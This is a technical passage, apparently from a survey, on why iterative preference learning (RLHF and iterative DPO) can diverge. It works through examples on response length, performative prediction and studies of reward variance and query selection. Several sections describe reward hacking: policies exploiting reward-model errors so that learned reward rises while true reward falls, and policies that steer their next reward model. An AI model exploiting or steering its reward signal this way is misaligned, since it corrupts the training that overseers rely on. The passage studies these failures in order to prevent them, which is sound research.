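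People compare pairs of these responses. Because the lengths are similar, w comes out close to the slope of the true reward at the policy's average length, which is 3 − L. At 150 words the slope is 1.5 points per hundred words, so the policy learns to write more. If each round uses the last policy as the reference policy, the policy that maximises J moves its average by 0.0625 × w/β. The distance from the peak therefore changes by a fixed factor each round:

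new L − 3 = (1 − 0.0625/β) · (L − 3).

The factor is about −0.6 with β = 0.039 and about −1.4 with β = 0.026. The table gives the average response length and the true reward at that length.

| Policy | Length, factor −0.6 | True reward | Length, factor −1.4 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 3.38 | 150 | 3.38 |
| After round 1 | 390 | 4.10 | 510 | 2.30 |
| After round 2 | 246 | 4.35 | 6 | 0.18 |
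| After round 3 | 332 | 4.45 | 712 | −3.97 |

Every label in both runs is correct. With the stronger penalty, the policy overshoots by less each time and settles at 300 words, but with the weaker one it overshoots by more each time, and the next round would require a negative length. The threshold between the two behaviours is β = 0.031.

The first round's labels favour 200-word answers over 100-word ones, and the reward model gives the longer answer an 82% chance of winning. In the run that settles, the next labels compare answers of about 390 words and rightly favour the shorter ones. The slope becomes −0.9, so the reward model now gives the 200-word answer only a 29% chance of beating the 100-word one, even though nobody's preference between those two answers has changed.

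The same problem arises in regression. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, fits straight lines to data whose true average at each x is x². The best line has a slope of 1 when x ranges from 0 to 1, −1 when x ranges from −1 to 0, and 0 when x ranges from −1 to 1. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) adds that an overly simple model looks better over a narrow range. In the length example, a held-out test on the current policy's responses would therefore look good in every round, even as the loop diverged.

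Keeping the old labels helps only partly. In the run that diverges, equal numbers of labels from the 150-word and 510-word policies give a slope of −0.3, so the next average is 438 words instead of 6. The average then falls to 149 and climbs back to 422, in slow swings that gradually shrink. The line is now fitted to labels from several regions at once, so it can slope the wrong way in the region where the policy is.

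A better fix is to give the reward model a second parameter, for L², so that it can represent the true reward exactly. With β still at 0.026 and enough labels to measure the curve, the average length rises from 150 words to 256, then 274, then 282, without overshooting. Labels on 150-word answers still change the scores of 300-word answers, but now correctly.

### Stable points and best points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that influence their own future data. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain on the new data, deploy the new model and repeat. Preference learning has a similar loop, although the policy mainly changes which trajectories people judge rather than what they think of them.

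Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Let x be 1 or −1, and let the model predict heads with probability 0.5 + θx. The prediction affects the coin, so it lands heads with probability 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. Starting from θ = 0, retraining moves θ to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and it settles at 0.25, where the predicted probabilities are exactly right. But θ = 0.33 has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. Its predictions are too extreme, but they make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

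Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if εb/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and b limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. Retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εb/γ. The factors of −0.6 and −1.4 in the length example work in the same way.

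If the number is 1 or more, retraining can fail. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. Direct preference training can also oscillate.

When the loop does settle, it may settle on a poor policy. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. In the length example, 300 words is both stable and optimal. The robot that stopped running shows how a policy in preference learning can be stable without being optimal. Its reward model fits every label on shuffling, the policy shuffles, and the next round changes almost nothing.

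Convergence may be easier than the 2020 condition suggests. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that depend partly on the deployed model and partly on something fixed, such as the quality of a video. With a suitable penalty on large predictions, retraining converges to a multiple of the fixed part, however strong the model's influence. If a click is 90% due to a platform's ranking and 10% due to quality, repeated retraining still leads to ranking by quality. However, the main proofs assume a model that can represent any function, and the straight line cannot do this.

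### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

Perdomo and colleagues connect their theory to Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. For example, a bank publishes a lending rule and applicants adjust their finances to meet it. According to *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the STA-RLHF method (2024) treated the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower.

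Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, use the same order of play to work out what the usual loop leaves out. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. For each policy, let φ*(θ) be the parameters that best fit labels on that policy's trajectories. The standard loop holds φ fixed while the policy trains. A policy that took the next reward model into account would maximise

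F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

By the chain rule, the gradient has two parts:

∇F = ∇_θ J + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J.

The first part is the usual policy gradient. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy would change the next reward model, and how that would change the policy's score. Standard algorithms such as PPO omit the second part.

They show that including the second part is equivalent to training the policy on a different reward:

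effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y), where I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y).

Here ℓ is the reward model's loss on a response, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. The vector I is an influence function, a standard statistical tool that gives the direction and rate at which the reward model's parameters would move if response y became slightly more common in the training data. The vector g is the average gradient of the policy's scores with respect to those parameters. The product of I and g measures how much producing y more often would raise the next reward model's average score for the policy's responses.

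The extra term is closely related to K. If H were the identity matrix, the term would add up the effect of training on y on the scores of all the policy's responses, including its effect through generalisation. Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy that ignores this term exploits the reward model's errors and ends up behaving poorly while scoring well, which they call alignment collapse.

But F still measures the learned reward, so maximising it may not give people what they want. In the length example, ignoring the KL penalty, the reward model fitted to a policy of average length L gives that policy a score of (3 − L) × L, which is highest at 150 words. A policy with perfect foresight would stay there to keep the slope steep, and its true reward would be 3.38 instead of the 4.5 it would get at 300 words. This result assumes that an empty response scores zero. The Bradley–Terry loss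 does not determine that score, which is a further reason to doubt that foresight alone is enough. Gauthier and colleagues use simulations and a special case to support the claim that foresight helps, but they give no general proof.

### A correction that includes the true reward

Calculating H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify the extra term. They replace H with the identity matrix, and they count only the effect of training on a response on that response's own score. For a reward model trained to predict the true reward U by squared error, the correction becomes

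−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖².

Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) multiplies this correction by a strength setting and adds it to the score. This lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. The simplification also removes the effect of one response on the score of another, so the correction does not act directly on interference.

Written another way, the corrected score is

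(1 − k) · r(y) + k · U(y),

where k is the strength setting times ‖∇r(y)‖². This is a weighted combination of the learned reward and the true reward. A policy trained on it should do better for the simple reason that it has access to the true reward.

Gauthier and colleagues also designed a variant that chooses a response without consulting the true labeller. It compares the last two versions of the reward model instead. If the latest update reduced a response's lead over a reference response, the variant treats that lead as too large.

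### Simulations with a known true reward

In the first simulation, the policy chooses a list of 50 numbers. The true reward depends only on the first three and has a single peak of 10, where all three equal 2. The reward model is linear, so it cannot represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, the standard policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers, and its learned reward rose while its true reward fell. The policy with the correction ended close to the peak.

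In this simulation, k is 1.2 at the peak, so the corrected score there is 1.2 times the true reward minus 0.2 times the learned reward. The policy is therefore mostly optimising the true reward. The simulation clearly shows that the standard loop can fail, but it provides little evidence about whether foresight would fix it.

Gauthier and colleagues also analyse an idealised version in which the policy moves each round to the action that the current reward model scores highest. They prove that it settles beyond the truly best action along its line of travel. If we put the simulation's constants into their formula, ignore the tiny weight decay and assume that the initial reward model points exactly towards the peak, the policy settles about 44% further from the origin than that best action, with a true reward of about 5 out of 10.

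At that point, the reward model also predicts about 5, so it is accurate about what the policy does. But it wrongly predicts that going further out would be better. The reward model in this analysis learns from a score for one action per round. Comparisons between nearby actions, as in the length example, would have shown that the true reward was falling.

The second simulation uses a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. The policy chooses ten numbers, and the true reward again has a single peak. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 training steps, and the reward model receives five new samples and trains on only the latest 50. The standard policy moved towards the peak at first but failed to reach it. The corrected policy, which again had access to the true reward, converged to the peak. Five random seeds gave similar results.

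### The test with Llama

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 500 iterations with one prompt each. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses of at most 32 tokens, and the reward model picked one for the policy to imitate. A frozen copy of Llama, acting as the true labeller, compared the chosen response with one it had generated itself, and the reward model learned from the result.

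They tested the standard loop and both versions of the correction on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers without being told which method produced them.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with the true labeller vs standard loop | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
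| Correction without the true labeller vs standard loop | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| With the true labeller vs without | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% result is clear, but the comparison is uneven. The correction used the true labeller's preferences for all eight candidates, while the standard loop used the labeller's preference only for the response already chosen. Those preferences depended partly on the probability the frozen Llama assigned to each response, and the policy started as the same model. The correction may therefore have worked partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to its starting point. A comparison with the untrained Llama would help test this, but the published comparisons cover only the three trained models.

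The version without the true labeller is a fairer test of the method, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test of whether the correction won more often. A two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so the p-value reflects variation between questions but not between runs. The estimate of the reward model's error did work well during training, when it had the right sign about 93% of the time.

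Gauthier and colleagues trained only the final layer of the reward model to save computation, which may also have increased interference. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) found that updates to a network's last layer caused much more interference than updates to its inner layers. Those experiments used a different kind of learning, so they suggest that the Llama test could have had the same problem but don't show how large the effect would be.

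### What a larger network and older data change

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption in their neural-network simulation, and it failed at all 81 points they examined. Without strong convexity, the best-fitting reward model may not be unique, and the formula for how it responds to the policy may not hold. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the simplification, but not the strong convexity that both versions assume.

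Two further experiments help explain the collapse. The first widened the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, increasing its parameters from about 1,400 to 69,000. The standard loop then largely avoided the collapse without any correction. The second kept the small network and varied how much old data it trained on. Increasing the store from one sample to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping all the data, 20,000 samples by the end, let the standard loop approach the best possible true reward.

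The second result shows that 32 units were enough to represent a useful reward, because the small network guided the policy well enough when it had more training data, covering the places the policy had been. With only recent samples, nothing in its loss kept the earlier scores in place.

The larger network may have disturbed its earlier scores less as it fitted the same 50 samples. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) reports less interference in higher-capacity networks that were learning to predict future rewards. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure interference directly, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. However, Tien and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a larger network when the labelled trajectories lacked the evidence needed to expose a false correlation.

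Older work on robot control also supports keeping data from every round. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) trained simple models of how a simulated helicopter moves. Each round, they collected half the new data from the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights, then fitted the next model to everything collected so far. They prove that this method either finds a policy that is good compared with the policies that the exploration data cover, or shows that no available model fits the pooled data well.

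In the hovering task, the method beat models trained only on exploration data and eventually outperformed the expert. An alternative that used expert data only in the first round improved at first, then plateaued. Ross and Bagnell warn that a simple model may ignore the exploration data if that data becomes a small share of the total. Keeping old labels may therefore not be enough if new ones greatly outnumber them.

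Pooling data from all rounds can make a method worse. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) gives an example in which a method that learns from all its past data moves to 10, 55 and 220 in successive rounds, although it could have represented the best answer, 0. By contrast, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) found that using data from earlier rounds improved convergence to a stable point.

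Old data can also slow learning if they contain an earlier model's mistakes. Hardt analyses a language model that trains on a mixture of real text and its own output. If half of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the error halves every round, and 0.1% of it remains after ten rounds. If the model also trains on all the earlier data, starting with a pool the size of one round, 34% remains. Old human labels do not have this problem if people's standards have not changed, because a correct comparison from round 1 is still correct in round 10. Wolf and colleagues consider sampling some labels from each round, as a compromise between keeping them all and keeping only the latest.

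Another option is to keep refitting the reward model to the policy's current region. Ackermann and colleagues refit it periodically during policy training, using their reweighted labels. In the length example, refitting could update the slope before the policy overshot the peak, but it would not help once the policy had reached lengths that no labelled response came close to.

### Errors that grow and errors that return

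Gauthier and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback on the policy's outputs "reinforces the very errors it exploits". In an appendix, they describe this feedback loop as a chase in which the reward model corrects its error in one region after the policy has moved on to exploit another.

Correct labels can reinforce an error, even though training on an overrated response should lower its score. In the idealised linear case, when the policy has gone slightly past the best action, to a distance of 4 from the origin, its true reward is 9.2 but the learned score is only 3.2. Training therefore increases the reward model's weights. This corrects the score of the current action but also raises the scores of worse actions further out, and the policy moves towards them.

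In the length example, each round corrects the slope at the lengths the policy produces now, but makes it wrong at the lengths the policy produced before. The error keeps returning because the line has only one slope for all lengths.

The neural-network results fit the second description better. Keeping all the data largely solved the problem, as we would expect if the reward model had been losing what it had learned about earlier regions. To test this directly, researchers could score a fixed set of old labelled responses in every round. If an overrated response's score kept rising while the policy produced it, the loop would be reinforcing the error. If its score fell and then rose again after the policy moved away, the policy would be moving from one error to another as the reward model forgot earlier corrections. Gauthier and colleagues report how the policy's true reward changes over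 time, but not how the scores change for responses the policy has stopped producing.

The distinction affects which remedy will work. Old labels help with a chase because they keep correcting the score in a region after the policy has left it. They help less when the reward model cannot fit the correct scores in both regions at once, because improving the fit in one then worsens it in the other.

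In both cases, the harm arises because the reward model shares parameters between regions and has too little capacity to fit them all. Hardt's analysis shows why both conditions matter. If a model can represent any function and has unlimited data, sampling one kind of response more often does not change the best score for any other, as long as every response still appears sometimes. The policy could then change the mix of labelled responses without interference.

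More capacity is therefore not harmful in itself, and removing all parameter sharing would be a poor way to prevent interference. A lookup table would never disturb an old score, but it also couldn't generalise from labels on answers of about 150 words to longer answers. The reward model with a parameter for L² could, and with only those labels it moved the policy from 150 words to 256 in one round.

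## Accuracy everywhere versus a useful signal here

A policy learns from differences between the scores of the trajectories it produces. A reward model can therefore fit people's preferences better overall and still be less useful for training the current policy. In the length example, the policy starts at about 150 words and the true reward peaks at 300. If people label pairs spread evenly over lengths from 50 to 550 words, the best-fitting straight line is flat, because the rise up to 300 words cancels the fall after it. Every response then gets the same score, so the policy learns nothing. Labels on 150-word responses alone give the line a slope of 1.5, which is badly wrong beyond 300 words but trains the policy to write more.

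A larger reward model could fit both regions, but labels are still limited. Suppose people label 100 pairs spread evenly over ten kinds of behaviour, and the policy currently produces only one of them. If labels on one kind don't improve the reward model's scores on the others, only ten labels help the policy now. Using all 100 on the kind it produces would cut the typical error in the scores for that kind by a factor of about three (the square root of ten). The gain is smaller if the reward model generalises correctly between kinds, because labels on the other nine then help too.

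### Labelling what the policy does now

Many methods try to choose the pairs that will improve the reward model most, such as pairs on which several reward models disagree. The chosen pairs often work little better than random ones. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that many of them show behaviour the policy no longer produces.

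The first experiment used a point that moves across a square towards a goal in the corner. A program compared five-step clips using the distance to the goal, and each run had only eight labels. Every run used PEBBLE, a standard method that stores past trajectories and draws pairs from them. Random selection and selection by disagreement often picked clips from places the current policy did not visit. Choosing recent clips instead made the policy learn much faster. The resulting reward model differed from the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly.

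Their full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE. It draws pairs only from the latest trajectories, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the policy's own training data from those trajectories, and it cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips. A simple bound motivates the first two changes. If the reward model's average error on the situations and actions the policy visits is ε, then

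average error in estimated long-term reward ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards and α is the error from estimating long-term reward. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 100ε. Errors elsewhere do not appear in the bound, but it covers only the current policy and gives no guarantee about behaviour that the next update makes more common.

The team tested QPA on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks and three robot-arm tasks, and a program supplied the labels. SURF, the other method in the table, extends PEBBLE by guessing labels for unlabelled pairs. Scores are averages over five runs.

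| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 79.6% | 50.0% | 84.4% | 100% |

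QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and number of labels. On the walking task, it did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. However, results varied widely between runs, especially on the robot-arm tasks.

Choosing pairs from recent trajectories accounts for at least part of QPA's gain over PEBBLE. When Hu and colleagues made only that change to PEBBLE, performance improved considerably on all three tasks they tried. Drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole history made QPA worse. They also warn that if very few recent trajectories are stored, the two clips in a pair can be too similar to compare usefully. QPA still beat PEBBLE on the cheetah task with 100 human labels.

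Later evidence is mixed. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested QPA on six robot-arm tasks with 250 to 1,000 labels. QPA averaged 53% success, the same as PEBBLE. It did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). The paper's own method, which prefers clips with clear movement in different directions and adds an exploration bonus, averaged 86% when built on PEBBLE. These results come from a rival method's developers, but suggest that recent pairs are not enough if they are hard to compare.

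*LEMUR* (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain pairs was only modestly better than choosing at random, and that the amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more. It did not test choosing recent pairs. *OPRIDE* (2026), which uses a fixed dataset, chooses pairs that are informative about the best policy rather than about the whole reward function.

### Three responses and two reward models

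Correct rankings can still teach slowly if the scores are close together. Suppose a policy produces three responses with equal probability, and their true values are 0, 1 and 2. The policy is a softmax with a separate parameter for each response. A small gradient step of size η on the learned scores changes the average true value by about

η · Σ π_i² · (r_i − r̄) · (v_i − v̄),

where π_i is a response's probability, r_i its score and v_i its true value. The bars mark averages under the policy.

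Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 rank every pair correctly, and the first step adds 0.02η/9. Scores of 1, 0 and 2 swap the lower two responses, but the first step adds η/9, 50 times as much. The mistake does little harm because the worst response gets the average score, so its parameter does not move, while the best response's parameter rises quickly.

The table compares these scores with three other sets. The gains are relative to the first row, and the last column assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty.

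| Scores for values 0, 1, 2 | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain from first step | Gain if scores are normalised | Final true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 2 of 3 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 of 3 | −50 | −0.5 | 0 |

With a KL penalty, accurate but closely spaced scores can lead to a permanently worse policy, not just slower learning. When β = 0.05, the best policy for scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 has an average true value of only 1.13, up from 1 at the start. With scores of 1, 0 and 2, the average is almost 2.

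### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by reward variance. For a given prompt, it is

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²],

where the average is over the policy's own responses and r̄(x) is their mean score. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, whereas variance depends on how much higher.

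They prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

V^(−1/3),

where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls a thousandfold, the minimum time in the bound becomes ten times as long. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also stops the gradient from growing quickly as training proceeds. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, the minimum time grows faster, as 1/√V. This matches the table, where scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 have 1/10,000 of the variance of the true values and produce 1/100 of the gain.

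Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be fast with a reward model whose accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses. This reward model scores one good response far above the rest, even if it ranks all the others in the wrong order. These are extreme cases, but the proof also shows that at nearly every level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others. The result does not apply to best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

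### Tests with language models

To test the theory, the team trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and existing pairs from UltraFeedback. They also made a sixth with perfect accuracy but low variance by dividing the true scores by 1,000 on half the prompts.

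| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

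The team first divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts, so the variance in the table is roughly the share of total variance that lies between responses to the same prompt. For the true reward, that share is about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which does not help the policy choose between responses.

The perfect model with low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training on learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the accurate models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. High variance is therefore most useful in short training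 runs, which are common in practice and are also used in a loop with frequent rounds.

Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on UltraFeedback had a correlation of −0.51. In four other versions of the experiment, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation than variance alone in all five versions, ranging from 0.29 to 0.94. This supports using variance alongside accuracy more than replacing accuracy with variance.

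### What normalising the scores can fix

Part of this effect is just scale. In the three-response table, dividing each set of scores by its own standard deviation removes the slower start and makes the perfectly accurate scores twice as good as the scores of 1, 0 and 2. The team's normalisation instead uses one standard deviation for all prompts, so prompts with shrunken scores still have much flatter scores than the others.

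GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that only this version adapts to each prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that if a reward model multiplies all the scores for one prompt by the same number, GRPO cancels that number out. GRPO should therefore undo most of the damage in the prompts whose scores were shrunk. If it samples only two responses, normalisation preserves only their order, so only the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own pairs matters.

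But normalisation also magnifies errors. Suppose we add an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the scores 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The best response then scores below the worst about 44% of the time, and normalisation makes the mistaken gap as large as a real one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model.

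Another option is to train the reward model to separate responses more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) does this for a learned cost function by adding a loss term that encourages variance. This raises an upper limit on the size of the policy's gradient, but a larger gradient helps only if it points in the right direction.

### Fast learning in the wrong direction

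Scores of 0, 2 and 1 have the same accuracy and first-step gain as scores of 1, 0 and 2, but lead the policy to the response worth 1. The average true value therefore rises at first and then returns to where it started. Scores of 2, 0 and 1 lower the average true value from the first step, 50 times as fast as the closely spaced accurate scores raise it.

Razin and colleagues found a milder version of this with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but the lowest accuracy on the policies' own responses. Training the 2.8-billion-parameter policy with it raised the model's own score by 0.58 and the true reward by 0.09. With GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the rises were 0.29 and 0.17. RM-Gemma-2B did not lower the true reward in these short runs, but much of the rise in its score was not matched by a rise in the true reward.

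Whether a reward error does harm also depends on what the policy is likely to produce. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrongly low score for a mediocre response can speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has 0.8 and 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. With correct scores, the first step raises the mediocre response's parameter about 18 times as much as the best one's. In simulations like this, the policy settled on the mediocre response and stalled there. When the mediocre response was also scored −1, the policy moved directly towards the best one.

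The same mechanism makes some errors more harmful. A policy can stall on a common bad response that gets a middling score, even if the best response scores higher. This could happen with three responses scored 1, 0 and 2 if the best one started out much rarer than the other two. By contrast, Shang and colleagues prove that, for a limited time, errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect training. The longer the training, the rarer those responses must be for the guarantee to hold.

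They used these results to design an accuracy measure that ignores a ranking error if the wrongly favoured response still scores below the policy's average. In tests with four policies and 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help, which is evidence against a simple rule that only local accuracy matters.

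### The cost for other policies

A reward model that suits one policy can fail with another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models that each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never produces the first model's high-scoring response gets almost no signal from that model, but it can learn quickly from the second model if it sometimes produces the response that model scores highly. In their experiments with public reward models, the best reward model varied between policies. One model scored 16 points lower than another on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, but raised true reward more for one of the Llama policies.

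Specialising in the current policy's responses can therefore make a reward model less useful later in the loop, and McKinney and colleagues found that such a model may fail to train a fresh policy. In the experiment with different mixtures of labels, going from no on-policy pairs to only on-policy pairs raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 7 points but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by 13.

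A mixture can avoid most of this loss. Replacing a quarter of an entirely on-policy training set with UltraFeedback pairs lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by 0.4 points and raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 10. Hu and colleagues got worse results when they replaced a fifth of their recent pairs with pairs from the whole history, but they had far fewer labels. Razin and colleagues trained each reward model on about 33,000 pairs, so replacing a quarter still left about 25,000 from the current policy. With only 100 labels, using 20 on older behaviour is a much greater loss.

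## Loops in which the policy supplies its own reward

A loop can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the implicit reward in place of a separate reward model. Changing a response's score then means changing how often the policy produces it.

### A policy as a reward model

DPO starts from the formula for the policy that maximises J. Written in full, this is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

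where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, could therefore put the implicit reward straight into the usual loss:

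L(π) = − Σ log σ(β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x))),

where a is again the preferred response. With β = 0.1, a policy that doubles a's probability and halves b's gives a a lead of only 0.14 points, or a 53% chance of winning. To predict a 73% chance, the policy must make a about 22,000 times as likely relative to b as it was under the reference policy. With a small β, a modest preference can therefore change the policy's behaviour a great deal.

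The loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not on how likely either is. Suppose the reference policy gives a and b a probability of 10% each, and training lowers a to 5% and b to 0.5%. The loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.58, although the preferred response is now half as likely. The other 14.5 percentage points go to responses that nobody compared, and the label does not determine which ones. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, in which training lowers the implicit reward of preferred responses.

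A team with a separate reward model can test it, average it with others or discard it before the policy trains on its scores. DPO has no such stage, because the training step that fits a label also changes the policy's behaviour, even if the label generalises wrongly.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and separate reward models built on Gemma and Mistral models with two to seven billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of experiments. When the prompts or responses came from other sources, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. Across five such settings, the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at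 worst.

Razin and colleagues trace this gap to surface wording. Making one word more likely takes probability from its synonyms. Suppose that at one point in a sentence the policy gives "large" and "big" a probability of 40% each, and training on a label raises the logit of "large" by one. The probability of "large" rises to 64%, and that of "big" falls to 24%. A response with "big" in that position now has a lower implicit reward, although it means the same thing. A separate reward model that represents the two responses similarly would raise the reward of both.

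The update formula shows the same difference. In a separate reward model, K compares whole responses. For the implicit reward, Razin and colleagues derive a sum over every pair of word positions, one from each response. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the words match and can be negative if they differ, especially when each word would have been likely in the other's place. The researchers also prove that, for one-word responses with fixed representations, the implicit reward model is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of words absent from the labels, however well it fits the labels.

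However, how well implicit reward models generalise depends on the kind of shift. Razin and colleagues trained separate and implicit reward models on mathematics problems, and both kinds were about 97% accurate on new problems from the same dataset. On a different mathematics test, which differed mainly in wording, the separate models were 99% accurate and the implicit ones 52%. On chat and code, both kinds were close to guessing. Among models trained on general chat, the implicit ones did better than the separate ones on mathematics and code. But the wording of a policy's responses constantly changes during training, and implicit reward models handle that kind of change badly.

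### Several rounds of DPO

In iterative DPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a labeller picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss. The trained policy usually becomes the reference policy for the next round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that this carries the effects of bad labels forward. If noisy labels raise the probability of a poor response from 1% to 10% in the first round, the reference policy for the second round also gives it 10%, so training penalises returning it to 1% but not keeping it at 10%.

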